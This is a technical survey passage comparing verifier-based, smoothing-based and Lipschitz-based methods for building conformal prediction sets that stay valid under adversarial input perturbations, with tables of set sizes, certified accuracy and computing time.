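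VRCP handles ℓ∞ attacks directly, but this doesn't give it a clear advantage over RCP1 at the radius tested. By the earlier conversion between norms, RCP1's 2.16 labels also hold against that attack, compared with 2.26 for VRCP-I. Covering an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255 requires an ℓ2 radius of 0.43, and covering 8/255 requires 1.74, which is far beyond the radii at which smoothing has given small sets. A verifier could do better than smoothing at such large radii, but only if its bounds stay tight.

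On ImageNet, set size depends heavily on the smoothing method. Massena and colleagues found that CAS returned all 1,000 labels at a radius of only 0.02, using 1,024 copies and 200 calibration images. RCP1's sets averaged 34 labels at radius 0.25. VRCP has no ImageNet result because the verifier could not handle a network of that size. For plain classification at radius 0.14, Zargarbashi and colleagues report that smoothing certified the correct label for 56.1% of images, against 35.0% for a deterministic method from 2023 on a different network. This comparison also favours smoothing on large images, though it measures accuracy rather than set size.

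### Training a network to have tight bounds

The same verifier can give much tighter bounds on one network than on another that computes the same function. Earlier, IBP gave the range [−1, 3] for a network that computes 1 + 2x₂ by adding and subtracting two neurons, although the true range is [0, 2]. Another network could compute the same values throughout that ball with a single hidden neuron:

f = 2 ReLU(x₂ + 0.5)

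Since x₂ lies between −0.5 and 0.5, the neuron lies between 0 and 1, and IBP returns exactly [0, 2]. Certified training steers a network towards weights like these.

In the basic method, which Gowal and colleagues introduced in 2018, each training step has four parts:

1. IBP bounds the logits over the ball around a training image.
2. The algorithm subtracts the true label's lower bound from every other label's upper bound, which gives the worst-case logit differences.
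3. It computes the usual loss from these differences instead of the real logits.
4. It adjusts the weights to reduce a mixture of this verified loss and the ordinary loss on the clean image.

The radius starts near zero and grows during training, because the bounds of an untrained network would otherwise be too wide to learn from.

The verified loss is closely related to robust calibration. If D_j is the upper bound on the difference between label j and the true label y, the loss is

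L = log(1 + Σ exp(D_j)) = −log(1 − s⊤)

where s⊤ is the worst-case score that IBP would give to this example. A score of 0.66 corresponds to a loss of 1.08, and a score of 0.45 to a loss of 0.60. Certified training thus reduces an average of the very quantities whose quantile becomes the threshold q⊤.

IBP gives the loosest bounds available, but Melis and colleagues note that training with tighter linear bounds has consistently given worse networks. They cite earlier work that attributes this to a less smooth loss. Training with IBP also makes the final network easier for stronger verifiers to bound.

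Training for narrow intervals lowers accuracy on clean images, because weights that keep the intervals narrow leave the network less freedom to fit the data. Newer methods therefore mix the verified loss with the loss on attacked images, which is lower than the true worst case. MTL-IBP takes a weighted average of the two. CC-DIST and AD-CERT also use a "teacher", a network trained only on attacked images. CC-DIST trains the new network to match the teacher's internal features, and AD-CERT, which Melis and colleagues introduced in 2026, trains it to match the teacher's output probabilities.

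The next table gives clean and certified accuracy, in percent, for ℓ∞ balls. Certified accuracy is the share of test images for which a verifier proves that the network gives the right label everywhere in the ball. The IBP and MTL-IBP rows come from CTBench, a 2025 benchmark that tuned the methods systematically.

| Training method | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
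| Attacked images only (teacher) | 88.7 / about 0 | 73.6 / about 0 | 46.8 / about 0 |
| IBP | 67.5 / 56.0 | 48.5 / 35.3 | 26.8 / 19.8 |
| MTL-IBP | 78.8 / 64.4 | 54.3 / 35.4 | 36.0 / 27.7 |
| CC-DIST | 81.6 / 64.6 | 55.1 / 35.5 | 43.8 / 27.9 |
| AD-CERT | 79.2 / 65.1 | 53.7 / 35.8 | 40.1 / 28.2 |

The teachers have the same seven-layer architecture as the AD-CERT networks, so the difference in clean accuracy is the accuracy lost by making a network verifiable. The loss is 9.5 percentage points on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, 19.9 at 8/255 and 6.7 on TinyImageNet. Certified accuracy rises from almost nothing. For each teacher, the verifier failed to prove any of the first ten images robust within 1,000 seconds.

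Kaulen and colleagues question how much of the apparent progress is real. They gave each method 300 training runs per benchmark and compared the whole range of trade-offs between clean and certified accuracy. Older methods did much better than in their published results. At 2/255, CROWN-IBP, a 2020 method that combines the two kinds of bounds, gained nearly 6 percentage points of clean accuracy over its published result. At 8/255, all the methods gave broadly similar results, so there has been almost no progress at larger radii since IBP training was introduced.

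Kaulen and colleagues also found that researchers commonly tune these methods on the test images. When they tuned on separate images instead, every trade-off became worse. The practice would do more harm in conformal prediction, where tuning on the calibration images could invalidate the guarantee as well as inflate the measured accuracy.

### Certified training and conformal sets

Jeary and colleagues expected VRCP to benefit from networks trained against attacks, but did not test this. A search up to December 2026 found no work that combines IBP-based training with conformal prediction sets. The closest work is the robust conformal training of Yan and colleagues, which relies on smoothing, and the Lipschitz-constrained networks of Massena and colleagues.

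The combination looks promising because the VRCP networks were weak. AD-CERT's network for radius 2/255 classifies 79.2% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 76.5% for the VRCP network. A verifier can prove robustness for most of the images that AD-CERT's network classifies correctly, at almost eight times the ℓ∞ radius in the VRCP test. On TinyImageNet, clean accuracy is 40.1% for AD-CERT and 29.7% for VRCP. Replacing the VRCP networks with AD-CERT's would not reduce clean accuracy, but a user who could otherwise deploy a far more accurate network would still lose some.

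Accuracy under attack gives a lower limit on the average set size, which certified accuracy does not determine. A strong attack reduced the accuracy of AD-CERT's CIFAR-10 network to 68.4% at 2/255. To cover 90% of true labels under that attack, at least 21.6% of the sets would have to contain both the true label and a wrong label ranked above it, so the average set would hold at least 1.1 labels. At 8/255, where accuracy under attack is 36.7%, the limit is 1.4. The real averages would be higher, since these limits assume that no set contains an unnecessary label.

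The training objective could also be better suited to conformal prediction. The verified loss averages over all training images, so training keeps lowering worst-case scores that are already far below the threshold. At a 90% target, q⊤ depends on the examples near the 90th percentile, and raising the scores of the hardest tenth even further doesn't change it. The loss also reflects the wrong labels' chances of entering the set only through the true label's probability. A loss that targeted the threshold and the expected set size might give smaller sets for the same clean accuracy, but training with it would have to use different images from those later used to set the threshold.

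## Computing time and the networks that can be verified

The next table shows where robust inference (VRCP-I), robust calibration (VRCP-C) and the smoothing methods do their heavy computation. Smoothing takes time proportional to the number of noisy copies.

| Method | Each calibration example | Each new input |
|---|---|---|
| VRCP-I | One ordinary run | Verifier |
| VRCP-C | Verifier | One ordinary run |
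| RSCP+, CAS, BinCP | Many noisy runs | Many noisy runs |
| RCP1 | One noisy run | One noisy run |

Jeary and colleagues timed both approaches on a server with one NVIDIA A40 graphics processor. The smoothing times are presumably for 1,024 copies, the number in their main comparison.

| Dataset | Verifier | Verifier, per image | Smoothing, per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | α-CROWN | 0.5 s | 0.09 s |
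| CIFAR-100 | α-CROWN | 7.2 s | 0.09 s |
| TinyImageNet | CROWN | 0.2 s | 0.24 s |

Verification took 80 times as long as smoothing on CIFAR-100 but slightly less time than smoothing on TinyImageNet, where the network was the largest of the three. Much of the difference comes from the choice of verifier, because α-CROWN recomputes its bounds many times while it tunes the slopes, whereas CROWN computes them once. Network size also matters. α-CROWN took 14 times as long on the CIFAR-100 network as on the CIFAR-10 network, which has one fewer convolutional layer and a tenth as many labels.

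With VRCP-I, users wait for the verifier on every query. At these speeds, 10,000 CIFAR-100 images would take 20 hours, compared with 15 minutes for smoothing.

### When robust calibration pays off

VRCP-C needs a long calibration but then answers quickly, so it can overtake smoothing if the system handles enough inputs. For CIFAR-100 with 4,500 calibration examples, the calibration times are:

VRCP-C: 4,500 × 7.2 s = 32,400 s, or nine hours

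Smoothing: 4,500 × 0.09 s = 405 s, or about seven minutes

After that, smoothing takes 0.09 s per input and VRCP-C takes one ordinary run of the network. If we neglect that run, VRCP-C becomes cheaper after

(32,400 − 405) / 0.09 = 355,500 inputs

Allowing a thousandth of a second for the ordinary run raises the break-even point only to about 359,500 inputs. On CIFAR-10 it is much lower, at 20,500 inputs. On TinyImageNet, VRCP-C takes less computing time from the start, since its calibration takes 900 s, compared with 1,080 s for smoothing. Any change to the network or the attack radius means calibrating again, so a system that changes often may never reach the break-even point.

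The comparison also depends on the smoothing method. BinCP can work with about 150 copies, which would move the CIFAR-100 break-even point to roughly 2.5 million inputs. VRCP-C never breaks even with RCP1, because both need one run per input and RCP1 takes far less time to calibrate. Its calibration needs only 4,500 runs, which a graphics processor could finish in about a second, compared with nine hours for VRCP-C. A defender would need a reason other than computing time to prefer VRCP-C, such as a guarantee that doesn't depend on keeping the noise unknown.

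### Why large networks are hard to verify

Smoothing a larger network takes longer only because each run takes longer. Verification has further problems, starting with the number of unstable neurons, since a complete verifier may have to consider every combination of their signs. This difficulty does not depend only on the function the network computes. Relusplitter, a set of test cases in the verification competition, rewrites a network so that stable neurons become unstable while the output stays the same for every input, which makes the same property harder to prove.

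The bounds also get looser as networks get deeper. Suppose each layer replaces two numbers a and b with (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2. Two such layers return the original a and b, so the true ranges do not grow. But interval bound propagation (IBP) multiplies the width of each interval by √2 at every layer, and after 20 layers its intervals are 1,024 times too wide.

CROWN makes no error in this example because the terms cancel when it substitutes backwards, but it does make errors at unstable neurons. If a neuron's interval runs from −r to r, CROWN's upper line is r/2 above the ReLU curve at zero, so doubling the interval's width doubles this gap. Gaps in early layers widen the intervals of later neurons, which makes more of them unstable and enlarges the gaps at those already unstable.

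Memory is another limit. CROWN bounds each neuron in a layer using a linear function of an earlier layer. If both layers have 65,536 neurons (a 32 by 32 image with 64 channels), this takes 4.3 billion coefficients, or about 17 gigabytes in 32-bit arithmetic. Software reduces the memory needed by skipping stable neurons, working in batches and using the fact that each convolutional neuron depends on only a small patch of the earlier layer.

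Transformers are even harder to verify because their attention layers multiply two quantities that both depend on the input. If both equal x and x lies between −1 and 1, their product lies between 0 and 1, but bounding each quantity separately gives a range of −1 to 1. An attention score adds up many such products, often 64, and then goes through a softmax. If there are only two tokens, bounding the difference between their scores by ±5 allows each attention weight to be anywhere from 0.7% to 99.3%, a range almost too wide to be useful for bounding the next layer.

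### What current verifiers can handle

The annual VNN-COMP competition best shows what neural network verifiers can do. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that α,β-CROWN won again, solving 3,164 of the 3,373 cases in the main track with one incorrect result. Vibecheck came second, solving 3,108 cases with no incorrect results. Two researchers built it in two months by having an AI coding agent write the code.

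The next table gives the best result by any tool on some of the image networks. In each case, a tool tries either to prove that a property holds for every permitted input or to find a counterexample.

| Networks | Size | Average time limit | Proved | Counterexample | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 ResNets | 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters | 100 s | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| TinyImageNet ResNet | 3.6 million parameters | 100 s | 139 | 39 | 22 |
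| VGG16 on ImageNet | 138 million parameters | 20 min | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Certified-training networks | 7 layers | 6 min | 27 | 11 | 22 |
| Image generators | 0.5 to 68 million parameters | 17 min | 8 | 12 | 1 |

These networks are much larger than the ones in the VRCP experiments, but the results don't show that VRCP would work on them. The VGG16 cases range from changing a single pixel to changing all 150,528 input values, so success on all 18 doesn't imply useful bounds over a full ball of ordinary size. The image generators have only five input numbers, so a verifier can split the input space into pieces directly. Training with CROWN also made the CIFAR-100 networks easier to verify.

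The entry closest to VRCP's own verifier was SuperSimple, which runs an attack and then tries only CROWN and α-CROWN. It proved 120 of the 121 provable cases for a set of malware classifiers, but none for the CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet or certified-training networks. The CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet benchmarks excluded images that plain CROWN could prove, so the failures there are informative only about α-CROWN. SuperSimple ran without a graphics processor and might have proved more cases with one.

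Even networks trained for verification can take a long time to verify. Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each of six such networks, with ℓ∞ radii of 2/255 or 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 1/255 on TinyImageNet. After 1,000 seconds per image, 2,994 of the 60,000 cases were still unsolved, and these alone took about 35 days of computing. At 2/255, widening the CIFAR-10 network raised its clean accuracy from 83.5% to 85.4% but also increased timeouts from 6.6% to 14.3% of images. If 14.3% of calibration examples timed out with no bound, VRCP-C's threshold for 90% coverage would be infinite.

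The two vision transformers in the competition are tiny, with two or three layers and 68,000 to 76,000 parameters. They classify about 60% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly. Their designers replaced the usual layer normalization with batch normalization to make verification easier. The cases use an ℓ∞ radius of 1/255 and a time limit of 100 seconds.

Work on language models has handled larger networks by verifying only parts of them. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) bounds the attention in single early layers of GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, and takes about one second per sample for the first layer. Writing out one attention score symbolically would take about 590,000 terms, so the method computes the bounds without doing so. CROWN did worse than IBP on GPT-2, though it did better on small models. The bounds cover only attention inside one layer, so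 they don't give a best-case score for any output.

### Numerical bounds and yes/no answers

The competition rewards only correct yes/no answers, which may give little information about a conformal score. If a verifier proves that the true label's logit stays above all the others throughout the ball, this guarantees only that the label's probability stays above 1/K, where K is the number of labels. For CIFAR-100, the worst-case score 1 − f(x)_y could still be almost 0.99.

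Many of the tools do compute numerical bounds on the way to their answer. α,β-CROWN's linear bounds are one example. Kaulen and colleagues describe a 2025 addition to it that discards settled parts of a branch and tightens the intervals of intermediate neurons, which cut the running time of one control problem by more than half. Two other competitors, PyRAT and CORA, enclose all possible outputs in a zonotope, a shape with a centre c and a list of directions g₁, g₂, and so on:

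{c + β₁g₁ + β₂g₂ + … : every β between −1 and 1}

Each output then lies within |g₁| + |g₂| + … of its centre value, which gives the bounds that VRCP needs. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses CORA's zonotopes to verify language models. The verification is sound but incomplete, a tradeoff made to reach that scale.

Verifiers that return only yes or no can still be used for both VRCP-I and VRCP-C. For VRCP-I, the defender checks whether a label's score stays above q throughout the ball. For VRCP-C, the defender can choose a candidate threshold t and check, for each calibration example, whether the true label's score stays at or below t throughout the ball. With 4,500 examples and 90% coverage, t is valid once the verifier has proved this for 4,051 of them, because the threshold from exact worst-case scores then cannot exceed t. Halving the range of t ten times locates the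 lowest provable threshold to within 0.001 and takes at most 45,000 checks.

Some answers in the competition are not proofs. SobolBox can declare a property true after sampling many inputs and finding no violation, which its author calls unsound. NNV and n2v include an option that uses conformal prediction and gives only probabilistic guarantees. A defender who used such answers in VRCP would lose its guarantee unless they accounted for the answers' failure rate.

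### Running cheap verifiers first

A defender can save time by keeping the slow verifier for inputs that a fast one cannot settle. Maleki, Sidibomma and colleagues (2026), in *Cascading Robustness Verification*, study this approach for ordinary classification. If the fast verifier takes time T₁ and certifies a fraction p of inputs, and the slow one takes T₂, the average time is

T₁ + (1 − p)T₂

The cascade saves time whenever p is greater than T₁/T₂. Suppose CROWN took 0.2 s on the CIFAR-100 network, as it did on TinyImageNet, and settled every label for 80% of images. Running it before α-CROWN would then reduce VRCP-I's average time from 7.2 s to about 1.6 s. The cascade would still save time if CROWN settled every label for only 3% of images.

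Maleki and colleagues tested two MNIST networks with 500 hidden neurons at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1. They used a fast verifier based on linear programming and a slow one based on semidefinite programming, a form of convex optimisation over matrices that gives tighter bounds. Used alone, the slow verifier took 329 minutes per image on a six-core processor and certified 88% of images for both networks.

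| Network's training | Certified by the fast verifier | Cascade | Cascade with staged constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| For semidefinite bounds | 42% | 191 min | 111 min |
| For linear bounds | 82% | 59 min | 35 min |

Both cascades also certified 88% of images. The basic cascade's time savings, 42% and 82%, match the shares that the fast verifier certified, because the fast verifier's running time is negligible. The staged version starts the slow verifier with only some of its constraints, adds more if the bound is too loose, and skips additions that barely help. This raised the largest saving to 89.5%.

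These percentages are relative to an extremely slow verifier. At 35 minutes per image, calibrating VRCP-C with 4,500 examples would still take 108 days on that processor. The method also stops as soon as it certifies an input, so it reports whether it certified the input rather than computing a tight bound. That suits VRCP-I, but VRCP-C would have to use it with the threshold questions described above.

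### Replacing the certificate with a calibrated test

ProxC is the calibrated test for a classifier's top label from Zargarbashi and colleagues' 2026 paper on the price of robustness. Its calibration uses 200 to 500 unlabelled images, and the method works as follows:

1. Run the expensive certificate on every calibration image.
2. Add noise once to each image that it fails to certify, and record the model's confidence in its label.
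3. Choose the lowest confidence cutoff that lets few enough of these noisy images pass.
4. For a new input, add noise once and approve the label if the confidence is above the cutoff.

Only images that the certificate rejects can cause a false approval, because the certificate is sound for the rest. If m of the rejected images pass the cutoff out of n calibration images in total, the rule for step 3 is

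(m + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ Φ(Φ⁻¹(α) − r/σ)

where r is the attack radius and α is the permitted rate of false approvals. With α = 0.05, r = 0.14 and σ = 0.5, the right-hand side is about 0.027, so at most 12 rejected images may pass out of 500. The next table gives results on ImageNet with a ResNet-50 and the same α and σ.

| ℓ2 radius | Certified by smoothing | Approved by ProxC | Measured false approvals |
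|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 70.1% | 56.1% | 2.3% |
| 0.25 | 64.9% | 46.3% | 1.3% |
| 0.50 | 54.7% | 29.0% | 0.3% |

At radius 0.75, smoothing certified 45.5% of images, but ProxC has no result because 500 calibration images are too few to satisfy the rule. The right-hand side of the rule falls to about 0.0008, while the left-hand side is at least 0.002 even if no images pass. Calibration would need about 1,200 images.

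ProxC reduces the number of network runs per image from 2,000 to 51, a factor of 39. Both totals include the 50 runs needed to find the label. A defender can also run the full certificate on every image that ProxC rejects. This combination approved 72.4% of images at radius 0.14, slightly more than smoothing alone because it includes some false approvals, but it needed an average of 829 runs per image.

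Heavier calibration makes larger radii possible. With a vision transformer at radius 0.5, estimating the risk from 20,000 noisy copies of each calibration image raised the approved share from 37.5% to 49.8%. It also allowed a radius of 0.75, with 38.9% approved. This takes ten million runs for 500 images, the same number that ordinary smoothing takes for 1,000 images with 10,000 copies each.

The calibration rule works with any sound certificate, so a verifier could replace smoothing in step 1. At 7.2 s per image, 500 images would take one hour. But ProxC's approval covers only the top label and gives no best-case scores for the other labels, so ProxC could not replace the verifier in VRCP-I.

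ProxC's guarantee is also weaker than a certificate for each image, because it limits false approvals only on average over images, calibration sets and noise. The rate can exceed the limit for a particular calibration set, and in one test with the vision transformer the measured rate was 5.8% against a limit of 5%. α limits false approvals as a share of all inputs, so their share of approved inputs can also be higher. At a radius where ProxC approves 29% of images, a 5% rate of false approvals would make about one approval in six wrong, although the measured rate at that radius was closer to one in a hundred.

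## Lipschitz-constrained networks and other deterministic bounds

A verifier has to do a new calculation for every input, and its bounds get looser as the network grows. Massena and colleagues avoid this with lip-rcp, a method that needs only one number for the whole network, its Lipschitz constant L_n, which limits how much the network can magnify a change in its input. If the score has constant L_s as a function of the network's output, then for every x′ within ε of x

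|S(x′, y) − S(x, y)| ≤ L_n L_s ε

The defender runs the network once, then subtracts L_n L_s ε from each score to get the best-case scores, or adds it to get the worst-case scores. These bounds are sound for every input in the ball, so the coverage proofs for VRCP apply unchanged.

lip-rcp uses the sigmoid score described earlier, 1 − sigmoid((g_y − b)/T), where g_y is the logit of label y. The slope of a sigmoid never exceeds 1/4, so L_s = 1/(4T). With L_n = 1, T = 0.1 and ε = 0.03, an attack can move any score by at most 1 × 2.5 × 0.03 = 0.075.

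### Why the network needs a small constant

Computing a network's exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard, but multiplying the constants of its layers gives an upper bound. In the two-input network from earlier, each of the two weight layers can magnify an ℓ2 change by at most √2, and ReLU never magnifies a change. The product is 2, so an ℓ2 attack of size 0.5 can move the output by at most 1. At the input (0.5, 0) this gives the range [0, 2], which is exact and slightly tighter than CROWN's [−0.03, 2.03].

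The product of the layers' Lipschitz constants is usually much larger than the network's true constant. Suppose one layer multiplies the first coordinate by 10 and the second by 0.1, and the next layer does the reverse. Together they leave the input unchanged, so their true constant is 1, but the product is 100. If each of ten layers has a constant of 3, the product is 59,049, and the bound would allow an attack of size 0.03 to move a logit by 1,771. A bound that loose would put every label in every prediction set. For ordinary Transformers the product isn't even finite, because their attention layers have no finite Lipschitz constant over all inputs.

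Massena and colleagues therefore constrain every layer to a Lipschitz constant of 1 during training. They also push the weight matrices towards orthogonal ones, which preserve the length of every change. The product was exact for the two-input network because its first layer is an orthogonal matrix multiplied by √2. After training, the defender can export the constrained layers as ordinary weights, so predictions take no extra time. In a test with a small network, the constraints lengthened training by 10% to 20%, depending on the batch size.

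Shrinking the outputs of a finished network does not work. Dividing all logits by 10 divides the constant by 10, but it also divides the gaps between the labels by 10. As Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues (2026) show in *LiST*, the attack size that a classifier can provably withstand stays the same. The network has to learn large gaps under the constraint, which costs accuracy. They trained ResNet-18 image classifiers on CIFAR-10 with different limits on the constant:

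| Limit on the constant | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy at ℓ2 radius 0.14 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.1% | 55.9% |
| 4 | 78.2% | 62.1% |
| 16 | 85.5% | 47.2% |
| 32 | 86.7% | 30.8% |
| 128 | 88.6% | 0.8% |
| None | 93.0% | – |

A small Lipschitz constant limits how much the network's outputs can differ between similar images. Suppose the network gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 on one photograph and "dog" a probability of 0.9 on another, with the other nine labels sharing the rest equally each time. The difference between the cat and dog logits then changes by about 8.8. The photographs must be at least 6.2 apart in ℓ2 distance if the constant is 1, but only 0.19 apart if it is 32.

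These figures are for the usual training loss. Dividing the logits by a small temperature in the loss has the same effect as a larger Lipschitz constant, so a network with constant 1 can be more accurate than the one in the first row. The temperature T in the conformal score works similarly, which is why the bound depends on the product L_n L_s and not on L_n alone.

### One shift for every input

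VRCP has two variants because a verifier's bounds differ from one input to the next. lip-rcp shifts every score by the same amount, d = L_n L_s ε. Lowering every test score by d has the same effect as raising the threshold by d, so the two variants coincide. With d = 0.075, the earlier threshold of 0.45 becomes 0.525 either way.

The defender therefore gets the advantages of both variants. Calibration and prediction each take one run of the network per input, and changing ε only requires adding a different number to q.

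The disadvantage is that the shift does not depend on how the network behaves near a particular input. At the input (−2, 0), both hidden neurons of the two-input network are off throughout an ℓ2 ball of radius 0.5, so the output is always 1. CROWN would return exactly 1, but the Lipschitz bound still gives [0, 2].

Massena and colleagues also give a tighter bound that uses the shape of the sigmoid. An attack can raise a logit by at most L_n ε, so the best-case score is

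1 − sigmoid((g_y + L_n ε − b)/T)

This makes almost no difference when q is near 0.5, where the sigmoid is steepest. But for q = 0.90 in the example, it raises the threshold only to 0.924, compared with 0.975 for the simple bound. Robust inference and robust calibration still give the same sets, because every logit gets the same allowance.

The choice of score matters more. The next table compares the sigmoid score with the softmax score (1 minus the predicted probability) on CIFAR-10 at 90% target coverage. The ordinary sets come from a ResNet-50, and the robust sets, for an ℓ2 radius of 0.03, come from a Lipschitz-constrained network with 25 million parameters.

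| Score | Ordinary set size | Robust set size | Robust coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 1.09 | 2.38 | 95.6% |
| Sigmoid | 1.14 | 1.72 | 94.9% |

A likely reason for the softmax score's larger robust sets is that its bound allows the label's own logit to rise by L_n ε while all the others fall by L_n ε. This changes the label's log-odds by 2L_n ε/T, twice as much as for the sigmoid. At the same temperature, a threshold of 0.45 would rise to 0.599 for softmax but only to 0.525 for the sigmoid.

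### Set sizes and speed

Massena and colleagues compared lip-rcp with VRCP, CAS and RSCP+ on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, using the calibration and test sizes of the VRCP experiments. lip-rcp produced the smallest prediction sets on all three datasets, with coverage closest to the 90% target. These results appear only in a graph, but the sigmoid score's 1.72 labels on CIFAR-10 were measured under the same conditions, and VRCP-I's published average at that radius is 4.45.

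As noted earlier, each method used a different network, so the comparison does not isolate the bounds. lip-rcp also had the benefit of a deep network trained to resist attacks. A second CIFAR-10 test put all the methods on one Lipschitz-constrained network with 10.7 million parameters, again at radius 0.03:

| Method | Set size | Coverage | Time per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| lip-rcp | 1.89 | 92.8% | 10 s |
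| CAS, 1,024 noisy copies | 2.30 | 94.6% | 2,615 s |
| VRCP with CROWN | Out of memory | – | – |

This test is fairer but still favours lip-rcp, because the network came from lip-rcp's training. CAS also used an untuned noise level of σ = 2ε, and Massena and colleagues acknowledge that a better value might improve its result. On the same network, lip-rcp and smoothing differed by about 0.4 labels and by a factor of 260 in computing time.

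On ImageNet, at an ℓ2 radius of 0.02, lip-rcp's sets averaged 111 labels with 97.4% coverage and took 0.012 s per image. CAS returned all 1,000 labels and took 7.92 s per image with 1,024 noisy copies. CAS had only 500 images for calibration and testing together, compared with 50,000 for lip-rcp. This difference does not explain CAS's larger sets, because lip-rcp's sets averaged 118.5 labels when it also used 500 images.

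The ImageNet result shows that a deterministic bound can work on a large dataset, but not that it beats smoothing in general. The comparison left out BinCP, which Zargarbashi and Bojchevski found to give smaller sets than CAS, and the later one-sample method RCP1. On CIFAR-10, Zargarbashi and colleagues found smaller sets with RCP1 than with lip-rcp, though they ran RCP1 on a large vision transformer. RCP1 and lip-rcp both need only one run per image, but lip-rcp's guarantee doesn't depend on hidden noise.

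lip-rcp's experiments and constraints cover only ℓ2 attacks. By the earlier conversion between norms, even an ℓ∞ radius of 0.001 on CIFAR-10 would need almost twice the ℓ2 radius in these tests. Networks with direct limits on ℓ∞ changes exist, and Massena and colleagues suggest combining them with lip-rcp in future work.

They tested only classification, though the same bound would work for regression. If each predicted quantile has Lipschitz constant L, an attack can move either end of the interval by at most Lε, so the robust interval is

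[f_low(x̃) − q − Lε, f_high(x̃) + q + Lε]

The Lipschitz constant also limits the damage from poisoned calibration images. If an attacker has changed at most k of them, and each change moves a score by at most d, the clean threshold is at most k places higher in the ranking and at most d higher in value. Massena and colleagues search for the largest possible shift under these limits. In a CIFAR-10 test with 4,750 calibration images, protecting against changes of ℓ2 size 0.25 in 50 of the images increased the average prediction set from 2.07 to 2.19 labels. This method does not protect against attacks on the test image.

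### Auditing ordinary prediction sets

Robust calibration computes the threshold needed for a chosen coverage level. A user who wants small sets may prefer to keep the ordinary threshold and use the audit by Massena and colleagues, which bounds how much coverage an attack could remove.

The audit uses m labelled examples that played no part in training or calibration. For a given ε, let k be the number of them whose true label has a worst-case score of at most q. No attack of size ε can remove these labels from their sets. The fraction k/m estimates the coverage that survives every attack, but it may be too high by chance, so the audit corrects it with the binomial distribution. Let

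F(j; m, p) = Σ (m choose i) pⁱ (1 − p)ᵐ⁻ⁱ, with the sum over i from 0 to j

which is the probability of at most j failures in m independent trials that each fail with probability p. (The published formula has a misprint in the exponent of 1 − p.) The lower limit on coverage is

1 − max{p : F(m − k; m, p) ≥ δ′}, with δ′ = δ/(2m − 2)

The audit's lower limit is 1 minus the highest failure rate that could still plausibly produce so few failures. The upper limit is max{p : F(K; m, p) ≥ δ′}, where K is the number of examples with a best-case score of at most q.

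With probability at least 1 − δ over the evaluation sample, coverage under attack lies between these limits for all radii and attacks simultaneously. The limits apply to the user's particular threshold, whereas the usual guarantee averages over calibration sets. The theorem assumes independent draws from one distribution, which is a stronger assumption than exchangeability.

Suppose m = 5,000, δ = 0.0001 and k = 4,250, so the attack-proof share is 85%. The lower limit is then about 82.0%. For a single radius chosen in advance, a one-sided lower limit at the same confidence would be about 83%, so covering all radii lowers the limit by only about one percentage point.

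Covering all radii at once loosens the limits so little because the true attack-proof share can only fall as ε grows. The proof picks at most m − 1 radii, spaced so that the share falls by at most 1/m between neighbours, and applies two binomial limits at each, which gives the 2m − 2 in δ′. The proof in the appendix also widens each limit by 1/m to cover the radii in between, but the main theorem omits this. A careful user would include it, although for 5,000 examples it is only 0.02 percentage points.

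Using a separate sample corrects a mistake in Theorem 2 of Gendler and colleagues, which also gave a lower bound on the ordinary method's coverage under attack. Their bound τ came from the same calibration data as the threshold. The coverage probability is a fixed number because it averages over all calibration sets, but τ changes with the data. If the true coverage is 0.5, the theorem fails whenever the calibration data give τ = 0.6. The proof relied on a lemma that holds only for a level fixed in advance. Massena and colleagues found the same error in part of a proposition in the 2024 paper that introduced CAS. Neither error affects the methods for building robust sets.

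The audit works with any sound bounds, including those from a verifier. On CIFAR-10, Massena and colleagues ran it with 3,000 calibration and 5,000 evaluation images, using CROWN on a small VRCP-style network and Lipschitz bounds on a constrained one. The guaranteed coverage under attack was higher with the Lipschitz bounds. Because the two networks differed, part of the gap may come from a real difference in robustness and not just from CROWN's looser bounds. On CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and ImageNet, they could audit only the constrained networks.

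### Calibrating for known attacks

A defender who knows which attacks to expect can avoid bounding the score over a whole ball. In *Provably Efficient and Robust Conformal Prediction under a Realistic Threat Model*, Carlevaro, Oneto and colleagues (2025) assume an explicit list of possible attacks and recalibrate the threshold for those attacks. They argue that most verification effort goes to attacks that are practically impossible, and that a defender can add new attacks to the list when they are discovered. The guarantee does not cover an attack until it is added.

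In *Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance*, Li (2026) fine-tuned language models to detect network intrusions by classifying connections from descriptions of their traffic. Random changes to the features an attacker controls reduced the coverage of ordinary conformal prediction to 39% on one dataset, against a target of 95%. Calibrating on traffic with the same kind of random changes restored coverage to 95%, but the average prediction set contained 4.2 of the five labels. A stronger attack, which tried 20 changes and kept the one that most reduced the model's probability for the true label, lowered coverage to about 87% for one model and 76% to 79% for another.

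### Scores the attacker cannot change

Li also proposes a defence that needs neither a list of attacks nor a bound. It computes the score only from features that the attacker cannot change. Let O(x) contain every input the attacker could produce from x, and let φ(x) be the part of the input used by the score. The method assumes that

φ(x′) = φ(x) for every x′ in O(x)

The score and the prediction set are then the same before and after the attack, so ordinary calibration gives coverage of at least 1 − α even if the attacker knows the model, the threshold and the true label. Robust methods such as VRCP and lip-rcp also guarantee 1 − α, but they do so by enlarging the sets, whereas this method loses the information in the discarded features.

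Removing the features that the attacker controls directly is not enough, because others may depend on them. For example, an attacker who changes the number of packets also changes the number of packets per second. Li finds such dependent features by changing the controllable ones at random and recording which others change. This search can miss a dependency that none of the random changes triggers, so it doesn't prove that the assumption holds.

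The test used RT-IoT2022, a dataset of traffic from internet-connected devices, with three language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and the 20-candidate attack:

| Features used by the score | Clean accuracy | Coverage lost under attack |
|---|---|---|
| All | 99.4% to 99.6% | 94 to 96 points |
| Without directly controllable features (one model) | 94.2% | 0.5 to 1.0 points |
| Also without dependent features | 85.7% to 92.2% | None |

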